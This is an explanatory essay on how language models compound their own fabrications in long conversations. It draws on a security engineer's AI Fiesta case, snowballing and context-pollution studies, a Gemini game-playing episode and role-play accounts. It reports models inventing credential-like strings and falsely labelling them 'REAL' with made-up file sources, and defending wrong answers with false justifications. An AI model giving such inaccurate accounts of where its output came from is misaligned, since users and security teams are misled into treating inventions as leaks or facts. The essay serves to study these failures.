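# How language models build on their own inventions in long conversations

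## How a session comes to build on its own inventions, and one documented case

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people converse with a large language model, a program that generates text. These models sometimes produce content that has no source, such as a court case, a quotation or the name of a server. Most people call this hallucination. Fabrication is a narrower term for specific content that the model made up and presents, or lets stand, as fact.

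Anyone who checks a single fabrication can discard it. In a long conversation, though, later answers can build on the fabrication, because the model reads its own earlier answers each time it writes a new one. For example, a model might mention a server that doesn't exist. A later answer gives the server a log file, and the next fills the file with dated failed logins. Eventually the conversation contains a detailed, consistent record of a computer system that never existed. The earliest fabricated detail in such a chain is the first invention.

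### What the model reads before it answers

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Given some text, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If $c$ stands for everything the model received before the answer began, and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the answer, then the software draws the $i$-th token from

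$$p(x_i \mid c,\, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The bar means "given". Each token the model draws becomes part of the context for the next one, so even within a single answer the model is continuing text it has just written.

The model itself retains nothing of the conversation between one answer and the next. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes each text-generation request to its models as "independent and stateless", so by default a programmer who wants a conversation has to send the earlier part of it every time. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Conversation state*, gives the example of a knock-knock joke, where the request contains the user's opening line, the model's reply and the user's next line. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, also has the programmer send the full history with each request, including the model's own responses.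 Both companies offer to store the history on their servers, but the model still has to read it again for each new answer, and OpenAI still bills every earlier token in a chain of responses as input.

A turn is one message from the user together with the model's answer to it. The transcript is the running text of the session, the model's own answers included, which the model receives again at every turn. Write $s$ for the developer's opening instructions, $u_k$ for the user's message at turn $k$ and $a_k$ for the answer. The input at turn $k$ is then

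$$c_k = (s,\, u_1, a_1,\, u_2, a_2,\, \dots,\, u_{k-1}, a_{k-1},\, u_k).$$

The software samples the answer $a_k$ token by token from $p(a \mid c_k)$, then adds it and the user's next message $u_{k+1}$ to the context, so the next input is $c_{k+1} = (c_k, a_k, u_{k+1})$. The answer was only one of many possible continuations when it was sampled, but it is now part of the input on which the model conditions its next answer.

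Suppose a user asks for the name of a company's main database server, and the transcript contains no such name. The model assigns some probability to each of many plausible names, and some to answering that no name is available. Say "db-prod-02" has a 2 per cent chance and the model happens to sample it. At the next turn, the user asks which logs mention the server. Because the name is now in the transcript, the model is far more likely to repeat it than to introduce a different server. The transcript records the name but not its probability, so a 2 per cent guess looks the same as a name copied from a real inventory.

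The context window limits how much of this history can affect the model's next answer. It is the text the model can read as it writes, and OpenAI counts the input, the answer and any reasoning the model generates toward the limit. One of the company's 2024 models has a window of 128,000 tokens, or somewhat under 100,000 words. When a session outgrows the window, part of it has to be left out. Google's *Manage application history*, another guide for developers, lets the application choose how, for example by keeping only the most recent messages or replacing older ones with a summary.

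Either method can keep an invention but lose the words around it. For example, turn 3 might contain a made-up server name and a remark that the name is only an example, while later turns repeat only the name. Once the window has slid past turn 3, it contains the name without the remark.

### What the transcript records about origin

Markers in the transcript label each passage as belonging to the developer, the user or the assistant, meaning the model. The software that sends the transcript assigns these labels, and a label does not verify who wrote the passage. Anthropic tells programmers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using Claude's.

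Claude models up to the 4.5 generation also accept a prefill, the beginning of an answer that a programmer writes and the model continues. Anthropic's example is a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant, with three lettered options. The programmer starts the answer with "The answer is (" and the model adds the letter C. Newer Claude models reject a prefill but still accept assistant messages that a programmer has written for earlier points in the transcript. Experimenters can therefore insert an invention into the model's supposed earlier answers, or delete one, and compare what the model generates next.

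Provenance, which is separate from role, is where a piece of content came from: retrieval, stored memory, the user, or the model's own generation. A single sentence in an assistant message can contain a figure from a database, a detail the user mentioned an hour earlier, and a name the model made up, all under the same role marker.

Retrieval is an actual look-up in a file, database or website. A model cannot do this on its own, so it relies on the harness, the software that passes the model its text, runs its tools and displays its answers. The harness lists the available tools in the model's input. When the model generates a request for one of them in the prescribed format, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the transcript and has the model continue from there. A common source is a vector store, a database that holds documents in numerical form so that a search can find passages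 close in meaning to a question.

When a model looks something up with a tool, the transcript records it. OpenAI stores tool calls and tool outputs as items separate from messages, and Anthropic requires programmers to return the corresponding blocks unchanged. But the sentences the model writes afterwards are not tagged to show whether they come from the look-up. A model can also produce simulated output, which is text in an ordinary assistant message that looks like a tool's result when no tool has run. A programmer could detect this by checking the raw transcript for a matching tool item, but a user in a chat window sees only what the harness displays.

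Account memory also adds text to the model's input. *What is the Memories feature?*, a help page from the French AI developer Mistral, describes details that a user can ask the assistant to save, and Mistral's documentation refers to "prompts that include Memories". True facts about a user therefore appear in the same input as the developer's instructions and the model's earlier answers.

The conversation history can also omit the model's reasoning. Many current models generate working notes before the visible answer, and those notes might contain the only indication that a name was made up. If programmers manage the history themselves and pass back only the visible text, the notes are lost. OpenAI advises them to pass the notes back with everything else.

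### The AI Fiesta case

In mid-2026 a cybersecurity engineer who publishes as Arjun watched a language model on a commercial service build new inventions on its earlier ones. He published a short account, *When AI memory, simulation and provenance collide* (Arjun, 2026), on the trade news site SecurityBrief UK on 11 August. A longer account, *When an AI Cannot Tell a Leak from a Hallucination*, adds the order of his questions, his confidence in each finding and the parts he could not explain. It circulates as a repost on an unrelated site, and searches for its title and phrases find no original.

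The service was AI Fiesta, which sells one subscription to many companies' models. The YouTuber Dhruv Rathee launched it in August 2025. The Morning Context's *Why Dhruv Rathee's unremarkable AI platform may still succeed* described it as an aggregator that offers little beyond repackaged services. Even so, Arjun found more than 500,000 downloads on its Google Play listing. AI Fiesta advertises a Compare Mode that shows several models' responses to one question side by side in separate panes.

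Arjun, working in his own paid account, wanted to know whether a user could still tell where a security-sensitive answer came from when one workflow combined system instructions, account memory and tool-like features. After an opening test in which one model displayed text resembling its system instructions, he turned to a search tool mentioned in the interface, apparently for a vector store. He asked the models to look for files with the generic names people give to files of passwords and access keys, although he knew of no such files.

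Several models answered that they had no access to a file system. In one response, the model said that anything it returned would be hypothetical, then produced a complete-looking file path, database fields, access metadata and strings that looked like credentials. The result also included "200 OK", a web server's code for success, and the label "CRITICAL FINDING". Later output included configuration data with the name of Zscaler, a network security company, and then a list of other files in the supposed store, with findings about them.

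Arjun then asked for a diagnostic-style document, and a pane branded as Gemini, Google's model, returned system-style metadata along with accurate facts about him. These included his engineering background and technical preferences, his earlier work with Zscaler's research group ThreatLabz, and his experience with the software that security teams use to collect logs and automate responses. He recognised these details as real account memory. An invented hostname containing Zscaler's name now appeared beside facts he knew to be true, so it no longer looked like a random placeholder.

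*When an AI Cannot Tell a Leak from a Hallucination* places the first Zscaler material before this disclosure. Arjun had given the platform no confidential information about the company, but his account memory contained his history with it. If the harness included that memory in the models' input from the start, this would explain why a made-up configuration file contained the name of a firm from his past. Only the platform's records could show whether it did. Zscaler is also prominent enough in its field that a model might have produced the name without the memory.

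From here Arjun deliberately followed the models' story by asking about nouns and structures in their answers. His questions led from a database name to a table, and then to incident records, log files and API endpoints, the addresses at which programs accept requests from one another. The endpoints led to routing configuration in the style of the web server Nginx, with upstream services, a Zscaler-themed internal hostname and private IP addresses, which an outsider cannot look up because organisations reuse them inside their own networks. "The model was building the map as the conversation developed," he writes in his longer article. In the shorter one he also reports logs of failed integrations and credential-rotation entries, and in both he mentions fields that resembled personal data.

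Partway along the chain, a model labelled a retrieval as simulated, and another response produced what it described as historical raw logs, also explicitly labelled as a simulation. Content that a model openly presents as an example is simulated output, and it becomes a fabrication when the label is dropped and the content is presented as fact. This distinction affects how to classify the case, but for much of the chain it is unclear from the accounts which outputs were labelled.

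The next stage removes the doubt for at least some items. Arjun stopped asking for more data and asked the models to sort what they had produced into "REAL" and "SIMULATED" and to explain the source of each item. One response listed an identifier shaped like an Amazon Web Services key, database details, a Zscaler key and a domain as "REAL", and attributed them to specific files in the vector store. Another model in the same workflow classed the same kinds of values as synthetic. One response then added further fragments to the credential-like strings, while another described those fragments as placeholders.

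To test the first claim, that the values came from files, Arjun asked for the files' complete contents. The reply retracted this claim and described the values as simulated and the named files as absent from the context available to the system.

By then, a model had invented the source as well as the content. It had generated a key and also the statement that the key came from a named file. *When an AI Cannot Tell a Leak from a Hallucination* illustrates this kind of claim with one of the filenames that Arjun typed into his first search. If the actual claims used those names too, then a filename that Arjun had guessed came back many turns later as the source of a document.

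### How much weight the case can bear

The case rests on one person's report. SecurityBrief's sister site IT Brief New Zealand ran Arjun's article under the tags "Opinion" and "Case Study", so it is a contributed piece, not the site's own reporting. Nobody has published an independent check. Arjun mentions a Gemini-branded pane but names no other model, and he doesn't say whether he ran all his experiments in one chat. If he used more than one, some details must have carried over through his own questions or account memory, because a transcript belongs to a single conversation.

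He also ran no controls. He could have asked the same question about log files in a fresh session, where the model cannot see the earlier transcript, or asked each question many times and counted how often the model invented something. Without such comparisons, nobody can tell how much of an answer depended on the transcript and how much on the question. A model asked for the incident records in a particular table may well make them up even without any earlier conversation.

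Each of Arjun's questions named something from an earlier answer and asked for the details behind it, so the path from database to table to records was partly his choice, as he acknowledges. He supplied none of the infrastructure details and writes that he had no prior knowledge of them, so the content of the record did not come from him. The case cannot show that a model would have extended the record without being asked.

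In Compare Mode, a user asks once and every active model answers, so a noun that one model had invented would presumably have reached the other panes as soon as Arjun used it in a question, marked as the user's words. AI Fiesta promises side-by-side comparison "without losing history", and according to Sumo's *AI Fiesta* listing, a user can switch models off and on during a chat and keep the history. The company does not explain whether the model in one pane reads the answers in the others. Arjun's statement that the models built an environment from their own earlier outputs could mean that one model extended its own answers, or that several extended each other's through the tester's questions.

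It is also unclear whether the values were invented at all. Arjun tested no credential and connected to no host, for good legal and ethical reasons, and he claims neither that Zscaler leaked the values nor that it didn't. Even if Zscaler checked every value and recognised none, he argues, they could still have come from pure invention, account memory, a stored document, or a real retrieval that the model then embellished. Retrieval logs and records of each model's input would show which, but he had no access to them. The final retraction doesn't settle the question, because it is another model answer and no better as evidence than the claim it withdrew.

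Anyone who investigates these systems from outside faces the same difficulty. hCaptcha is a company that makes tests to tell people from bots. Its *Research: Verifying Security Issues in Generative AI APIs* (2026) examines whether Google's Gemini service leaks prompts between users. The company's researchers point out that some hallucinations will look identical to real security flaws, so an interesting output has to be replicable before it counts for much. Arjun's case did not reach that stage. He reported the behaviour to AI Fiesta, first through an automated support agent and then repeatedly during July, but had received no substantive reply from a person by the time he prepared his evidence.

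He reasonably has high confidence that the interface displayed realistic logs, routes and credentials, as well as true facts about him. He has low confidence in the models' output about where the material came from, which is why he wants the platform to keep the record of provenance. By far the most likely explanation is that the models invented the values, given the generic filenames, the explicit simulation labels and the contradictory claims about source. The case is best read as a clear illustration of how the record grows, and it cannot show how often this happens.

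The model receives the transcript again at every turn, which explains how an invented file could still be available ten questions later. It doesn't explain why the record kept growing, since the refusals and warnings were in the history too. Unless the harness had cut it, the model that wrote "hypothetical" before its first result would have received that word back along with the file path, and it could consistently have answered next that there was no table to describe. Several models, asked to search for the same files, had stopped at the start.

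## The view that models stay consistent with what they have already written

One explanation for why models build on their own inventions is that they are trained to predict how a text will probably continue, and in most texts the probable continuation agrees with what came before. If a model names a server in one answer, its later answers therefore build on that name, whether or not the server exists.

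### Why training favours agreement with earlier text

In the first stage of training, a model processes a vast collection of documents that people wrote. For a document with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the training software adjusts the model so as to reduce

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

The sum is large when the model gave little probability to the tokens the author used. Authors tend to stay consistent with their own facts. If an incident report names a server in its opening paragraph, the same name will probably appear in the fourth, and the log excerpt at the end will probably come from that server. Carrying names and numbers forward helps a model predict such documents, so training strengthens the tendency.

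Users usually benefit from this consistency. A heroine keeps her name from one chapter to the next, and a program calls its functions by the names they were defined with. But the person who wrote the incident report had presumably looked up the server's name, while a model continues in the same way from a name that the software drew at random.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) first stated this view in full for chat models in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They used "snowballing" to mean making further false statements to fit an earlier one. Researchers on machine translation had already described errors that compound as a text gets longer. Zhang and colleagues added evidence that a model can often recognise the later errors when it sees them on their own.

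In the version they presented at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is exposure bias. During training, the model always continues text that someone else wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. The second is that published documents rarely contain their writers' corrections. People usually fix mistakes before the final draft, so the model sees few examples of a writer withdrawing a claim made a few lines earlier.

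Both causes are conjectures that the researchers did not test by training a model differently. They apply best to the first stage of training. Many current models later learn from answers they generated themselves, some of which contain corrections.

### One arbitrary name and what follows from it

The following example is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

As in the earlier example, a user asks for a server name that isn't in the transcript, this time for the machine that holds a company's payment records. Suppose the model gives a thousand plausible names an equal probability of 0.1 per cent each, and the software randomly picks "fra-pay-db-03". When the user next asks for the server's network address, the chance that the answer uses this name may have risen to 98 per cent.

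The name also narrows the model's other choices. "fra" suggests Frankfurt, so the model picks a subnet, a block of neighbouring addresses, from perhaps twenty that would suit a European office. "db" suggests a database, so the log lines record failed database logins. They include the address from the previous answer and Central European timestamps, which might leave fifty likely versions. The incident number then has to match the year in the logs and the style of the other identifiers, which leaves perhaps ten options.

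Write $h$ for the hostname, $s$ for the subnet, $l$ for the log lines and $n$ for the incident number. The probability of this particular record is

$$p(h)\,p(s \mid h)\,p(l \mid h, s)\,p(n \mid h, s, l) = \tfrac{1}{1000}\cdot\tfrac{1}{20}\cdot\tfrac{1}{50}\cdot\tfrac{1}{10} = \tfrac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}.$$

The chance of guessing the record in advance was one in ten million, yet each detail was an ordinary continuation of the ones before it. If the user later asks for a summary of the incident, and each of the four details has a 98 per cent chance of recurring, the probability that all four recur is $0.98^4$, or about 92 per cent.

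Replies that would stop the invention also become less likely. When the user first asks about a server, "I have no record of that server's name" may be a fairly likely reply. After the model has supplied a name, an address and a page of logs, that reply would contradict three earlier answers, and few documents describe a machine in detail and then deny all knowledge of it.

If models build on their inventions by staying consistent with what they have already written, a model should sometimes generate a false statement to fit an earlier one, even though it would reject the new statement if it were presented separately. Without the earlier text, the model should not generate the false statements that depend on it. Researchers have looked for both effects.

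### False reasons for a wrong first word

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, chosen so that a model defending a wrong answer would have to make a false claim that anyone can check. In one set, each question asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. All the numbers were prime, so a model that answered "no" could only justify its answer with factors that don't exist. In another set, each question asked whether a given US state had ever had a senator who attended a given college, and the true answer was always no. In the last set, each question listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible.

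On yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, GPT-4 gave "Yes" or "No" as its first token 95.67 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) did so 98.40 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues use mathematical results about the transformer, the design behind these models, to argue that a model cannot carry out all the steps while it computes a single token. If so, the first word is often a guess. ChatGPT answered about 60 per cent of the questions wrongly and GPT-4 about 83 per cent, and both gave a justification after every wrong answer.

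When asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 said no and gave the factors 13 and 745, but their product is 9,685. For the prime 10,733, it gave 3 × 3,577, which is 10,731. Both products are close to the original numbers, so the factors look right to a reader who doesn't multiply them.

The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim on its own in a new session, for example whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. Zhang and colleagues later added Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, which recognised 94 per cent. A lack of knowledge can't explain such errors, because the model could give the right answer about 13 when its earlier "no" wasn't in the conversation.

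GPT-4 showed this effect when asked whether New Hampshire ever had a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. It answered "Yes" and named John P. Hale. In a single sentence, it correctly wrote that he graduated from Bowdoin College, then added that he later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. When the researchers asked separately about his college, GPT-4 answered Bowdoin and ruled out Pennsylvania, so it linked Hale to Pennsylvania only where the link supported its earlier "Yes".

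The recognition figures are averages over three sets with very different results. ChatGPT recognised about 97 per cent of its false flights but only 37 per cent of its false factors. The claims were also false by design, so the right reply to the check was "no", and a model that tended to answer "no" in short factual checks would have scored well without recognising the errors. This weakens the inference that the model had the knowledge to avoid its errors. It doesn't change the other half of the result, which is that the false factors appeared after the wrong first word and served to support it.

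Further tests by Zhang and colleagues fit this view. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the software pick less probable tokens more often, hardly changed the error rates, so the wrong answers were not just due to chance. Adding "Let's think step by step" to each question had a much larger effect. The models then usually worked through the problem before they answered, so they had no earlier answer to stay consistent with. GPT-4's error rate fell from 83 to 4 per cent and ChatGPT's from 60 to 9. But when the researchers combined three such problems into one question, both models got more than half of the questions wrong despite the instruction, and they could separately recognise the false support they had given in over 65 per cent of those cases.

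These experiments took place within one answer, with models that are now several generations old. Models predict text the same way across turns, but a conversation gives them more chances to change course, because the user speaks between answers and dozens of other sentences besides the false one influence what the model writes next.

### From one answer to a whole conversation

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked in real conversations for context pollution, in which errors, inventions or habits of style carry over from a model's earlier answers into later ones. They took 150 chats of five to ten turns from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and had a more recent model, GPT-5.2, answer the users' messages again with the full conversation history in context. They found context pollution in 104 of 729 turns, about 14 per cent,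 spread over 59 of the 150 conversations.

In 39 of those turns, GPT-5.2 kept to the story or task of an earlier answer although the user had asked for something else. In another 30, it reused faulty or unsuitable code. In 27, it repeated a false fact from an earlier answer as true. These 27 turns are the closest to the invented server and make up just under 4 per cent of all turns. They come from ordinary users working on homework, stories and programs, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens when someone keeps asking for more detail about a nonexistent network.

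A model might also go wrong late in a conversation simply because the input has become long. To separate the two explanations, Huang and colleagues took the 96 flagged turns from these three categories and replaced every earlier answer with unrelated text of the same length, using random Python code for coding problems and random Wikipedia passages for the rest. They left the user's messages unchanged. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the flagged problem did not recur in any of the 96 cases.

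In one of the new answers, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". Those replies were Wikipedia passages that the researchers had inserted, and only the assistant label in the input connected them with the model. In most of their experiments, Huang and colleagues kept the earlier answers from the original chats, which GPT-4 models had written, so GPT-5.2 may have carried forward another model's work there too. This is compatible with the consistency view, which depends on what the transcript contains, not on who wrote it.

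The result of zero out of 96 is less conclusive than it may seem, because a language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, did all the judging and the researchers checked only some of its verdicts by hand. The model judged whether claims were false without looking anything up. At least one published case also rests on a guess about where the error came from. GPT-5.2 attributed an economics paper to the wrong authors, and Huang and colleagues trace the mistake to an earlier answer that had "likely" drawn on research by the people it wrongly named.

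The test's result is also close to being true by definition, because an error counts as carried over only if an earlier answer contains it, and random Wikipedia passages contain nothing relevant to carry over. GPT-5.2 might have invented a new falsehood in place of the old one, and the judge could still have correctly reported no pollution. A useful control would have been to regenerate the same 96 answers with the original history intact. Some of the flagged errors would probably have disappeared in that condition too, because the model samples different tokens each time. The filler experiment does show that these particular errors depended on the content of the earlier answers, not just on length.

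The strongest evidence in the paper comes from problems with known solutions, because the answers can be checked without relying on a judge. Huang and colleagues gave models 103 arithmetic word problems one sentence at a time, with and without the models' earlier answers in the input. Accuracy partly recovered when those answers were left out. In one problem, John cuts up a tree and sells the planks. The user's early message gave only the tree's height, 80 feet. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, assumed the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. At the next turn the user added that 80 per cent of the tree was usable, and the model took 80 per cent of 44.2. It divided the result into logs by volume, multiplied by the number of planks and got \$97.80. The right answer is \$96, which the model found when its earlier answers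 were left out.

The invented diameter doesn't affect the correct number of logs, although Huang and colleagues present it as the cause of the wrong total. Each log is as wide as the tree, so 64 usable feet make 16 four-foot logs whatever the width. The total was wrong because the model also miscalculated the volume in the answer where it invented the diameter. A cylinder of those dimensions holds about 43.6 cubic feet, not 44.2. This error affected the total only because later turns reused the result and kept working in cubic feet, a method that the invented diameter had introduced and the problem never needed.

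A case from GPT-5.2 more obviously resembles the invented server, and it shows that a user's correction can fix one invented detail while leaving others in place. The user was building an Android app with Vico, a library for drawing charts, and the model wrote code that imported parts of the library from addresses that don't exist. The user objected and pasted in the correct way to call the functions. GPT-5.2 agreed and changed the function names to match, but it kept the false import addresses, which the user hadn't mentioned. They were still in the code a turn later. When the earlier answer was not in its input, the model wrote the correct addresses.

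### False premises that somebody else planted

It is hard to tell where a false statement began in a real conversation, so some researchers plant one and track it through later turns. For *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built nearly 5,000 six-turn dialogues about photographs and tested eleven models on 2,000 of them. In the first two turns, a simulated user asks about things that are in the photograph. At turn 3, the user asks a question that assumes something false, such as why an animal is running when the photograph shows no such animal. The user refers back to the false item with a pronoun at turn 4 and asks the model to draw a conclusion from it at turn 5. At turn 6, the user tells the model to look closely at the photograph again.

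A correct answer at turn 5 has to reject the premise. Many models reasoned from it instead, and so produced new false statements that followed sensibly from the planted one. The percentages of correct answers for five of the eleven models were:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.95 | 56.95 | 26.70 | 9.35 | 69.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.25 | 50.95 | 24.25 | 10.60 | 74.40 |
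| GPT-5 | 67.95 | 46.70 | 51.85 | 49.35 | 77.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.05 | 61.25 | 59.45 | 65.15 | 76.35 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.60 | 69.25 | 63.95 | 62.55 | 78.25 |

The jump at turn 6 resembles the result that Zhang and colleagues got in their new sessions. The model had the image throughout, and changing the question was enough to make its answer match the image again. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the accumulated text suppresses the visual evidence without erasing it. As they acknowledge, though, their turn-6 question is a strong hint that something has gone wrong, so the jump doesn't show that a model would recover by itself.

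The table only partly supports the view. Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 did about as well at turn 5 as at turn 1, so earlier text does not affect every model equally. The false premise also came from the user, who repeated it at turns 4 and 5, so a model that accepts it may be deferring to the user rather than to its own past answers. For example, Qwen3-VL-32B handled the false premise correctly at turn 3 in more than half of the dialogues, but got all of turns 3, 4 and 5 right in only 4.15 per cent. If its own rejections were in the history, a tendency to stay consistent with them should have helped it keep rejecting the premise.

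There is also reason for some caution about the absolute numbers. The questions change from turn to turn, so part of any rise or fall may reflect how hard the questions are. GPT-5 did the scoring and was also one of the models tested, although the scores it gave correlated well with those of three human experts.

Planted errors also change form as they pass between models. *The Hallucination Snowball*, a 2026 paper, follows 346 of them through a chain of four model-based agents that write financial analyses, each working from the previous agent's output. A false figure in the first stage becomes a calculation based on it, then a passage of prose, then a conclusion that an editing agent has approved. OpenAI's GPT-4o detected 72.0 per cent of the errors at the first stage and 50.9 per cent at the last. A false revenue figure is easy to compare with the accounts, but a later sentence about healthy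 growth no longer contains the figure. Each agent treated the previous agent's output as given, so none was defending its own words.

### An impossible errand in a video game

In most of these dialogues, a user keeps prompting the model. An agent, a model that works through a long task by choosing its own next steps, can keep acting on a false premise without a user's prompting. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes an example from a Pokémon game that Gemini played. A thirsty guard blocks the way, and in later remakes of the game the player has to bring him an item called TEA. Gemini set out to find TEA even though it was playing the original game, where the item doesn't exist.

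A long Pokémon game doesn't fit into a context window, so the model kept a running summary and a list of goals. Breunig (2025), in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, explains that once a false item had entered the goal list, the model returned to it repeatedly. *Gemini 2.5* calls this "context poisoning" and describes summaries and goals full of misinformation about the state of the game, which could take a very long time to undo. The model could become fixed on impossible goals. In some cases it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, because the game then moves the player to another place.

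The case is an observation without a control, but unlike the chat experiments, it shows a false item in the summary or goal list returning with every later input, even after the harness has discarded the turn the item came from. Nobody asked Gemini for more about the tea. The goal list prompted it to continue, as Arjun's follow-up questions did in the AI Fiesta case.

According to Google's report, the prompt for a second run told Gemini to play like a complete newcomer and disregard what it had learned about the game, partly to reduce errors that came from training. The tea was such an error. It was a fact about a different version of the game, and its first appearance did not come from Gemini's own earlier text.

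### Where the first invention comes from

In all of this evidence, the view accounts well for later inventions in a session but explains little about the first. Zhang and colleagues attribute the false factors to the wrong "no" that came before them, but they attribute the "no" itself to the limits of what a model can compute in one step. In *MM-Snowball* and the financial pipeline, the researchers supplied the first error. Qwen3-4B made up the width of John's tree when there was no earlier width to agree with. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, look for the cause of the first invention in training and evaluation procedures that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

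A defender of this view could extend it to say that a model stays consistent with its whole input, including the user's question. Someone who asks for the files that contain passwords assumes that files exist. An invented path would then be consistent with the question, just as later logs are consistent with the path. This probably explains part of the AI Fiesta case, where Arjun began with plausible filenames. But several models replied to the same request that they had no access to a file system. And the question "Is 9677 a prime number?" contains no false assumption, yet it still got a false answer.

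Even when earlier text influences a model's output, the model can still contradict it. When Arjun asked for the complete contents of the files, a model withdrew the claim that the files existed. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 identify its mistake and revise its answer in a limited number of cases. A request for the whole file may make the invention so hard to continue that a retraction becomes more probable, though nobody has tested this.

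This view has more trouble explaining the loss of the refusals and the word "hypothetical" in Arjun's case, since consistency with earlier text should have preserved them as well as the file path. The user may explain part of the difference. Arjun's next question referred to the database in the path but not to the warning, so the next answer had to fit the database. The later detail also conflicts with the warning less than it first appears to. A model that has called a server hypothetical can describe its logs for ten more turns without contradicting itself, because the logs can be hypothetical too.

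## The view that the model is continuing a fiction

Another explanation is that the model is continuing a fiction. If a user asks for a detective story, the model has to invent a victim, and it should keep the victim's name and injuries the same in later chapters. On this view, an invented server is also part of a scene the model is playing out. The model is doing its task well when it keeps the server's details consistent, and the fault begins when the conversation stops treating the scene as fiction.

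### A part that nobody fixed in advance

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, *Nature*, 2023) sets out this account for chat models. The developer's opening instructions describe an assistant and may include sample dialogue. The model learned to continue human writing, so it continues this opening with what someone who fits the description would probably write. Shanahan and colleagues call this role-playing a character. Every later message adds to the description, so a user can steer the model into a character its developers never intended, sometimes without noticing.

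This suggests why the model invents the first detail, which the consistency view largely doesn't explain. In most writing, when someone asks an engineer for the name of a server, the engineer gives one. If a model is playing the engineer and the transcript contains no name, making one up may fit the part better than saying it doesn't know.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre, because it settles the part as it goes along. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it. A model, they argue, chooses nothing at the start and generates each answer to fit the answers already given. Let $O_0$ be all the objects the model might name. If the user asks question $q_k$ and the model answers $a_k$, the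 objects still possible are

$$O_k = \{\,o \in O_{k-1} : r(o, q_k) = a_k\,\},$$

where $r(o, q)$ is the right answer to question $q$ for object $o$.

Suppose the answers so far establish that the object is made of metal and fits in a pocket. The user gives up, and the model replies that it was thinking of a key. If the user regenerates that reply, the new one may name a coin, which fits the answers equally well. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares it with a "surprise version" described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the object is determined only through the questions.

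A model can invent a file in the same way. A user asks what is in a configuration file, and the model answers that it contains the settings for a customer database. That rules out every file about something else. The user asks where the database runs, and the answer rules out every file that gives a different address. After ten such questions, the answers all describe one file, although no file existed when the questions began. The details accumulate faster than in the game, because one answer about a file can settle a dozen of them.

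### A test with Hangman

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested whether a model hosting Hangman has chosen a word. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and the other player guesses its letters. The researchers had a model host the game for four turns, then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the game so far, and one was the revealed word. A host with a fixed word would say yes to that word and no to the other four.

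Baldelli and colleagues ran 50 games with each of four openly available models, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba. When the models could see only the visible conversation, they passed in 2 to 12 per cent of the games. When their hidden working notes were also kept from turn to turn, they passed in 82 to 98 per cent. The models could host the game, but they lost the chosen word without the notes. Shanahan and colleagues had anticipated this, remarking that a model could easily overcome the problem by recording an object in a hidden monologue. If a model decides in its notes to make up an example file, that decision can be lost in the same way.

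In a second task, the models played a patient with a hidden illness while the questioner asked about symptoms, as a medical student might for practice. Without their notes, the models passed in 2 to 26 per cent of these conversations. Keeping the notes raised the best result to 82 per cent but hardly helped one of the Alibaba models, which often named the illness outright.

The models also failed in different ways. The smaller OpenAI model typically rejected every candidate, including the one it had revealed in another branch, while the larger model often confirmed several different words. The rejections are still consistent with the account, because if hundreds of words fit the game, any one of them is probably not the secret word, and "no" is a plausible answer in each separate branch.

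Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model restricted to the visible conversation cannot keep a secret fixed while the transcript still allows more than one. Suppose two secret words both fit the game so far, and the next guess requires a different answer for each. The model receives the same input in both cases, so it produces the same distribution of answers, which cannot be right for both words. The proof shows that such a model can't host the game for every possible word, but a model that always played "jazz" would stay consistent and pass the test without remembering anything.

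The same caution applies to servers. If a model is much more likely to generate "db-prod-01" than other server names, it may repeat that name across new sessions. A user could easily mistake the repetition for evidence that the server exists.

### A computer that existed only in the transcript

In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jonas Degrave set up an explicit fiction with it. He told the model to act as a Linux terminal, a window where people type commands to a computer, and to reply only with what the terminal would display.

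The model responded as though it had a file system. Degrave created a file, and the model displayed its contents when he later asked for them. He ran a short program and got the correct first ten prime numbers. The model also gave plausible replies to commands that would normally reach the internet. Willison (2022), in a short post about Degrave's account that is also titled *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT*, notes that by the end the model was inventing responses from an imagined version of itself.

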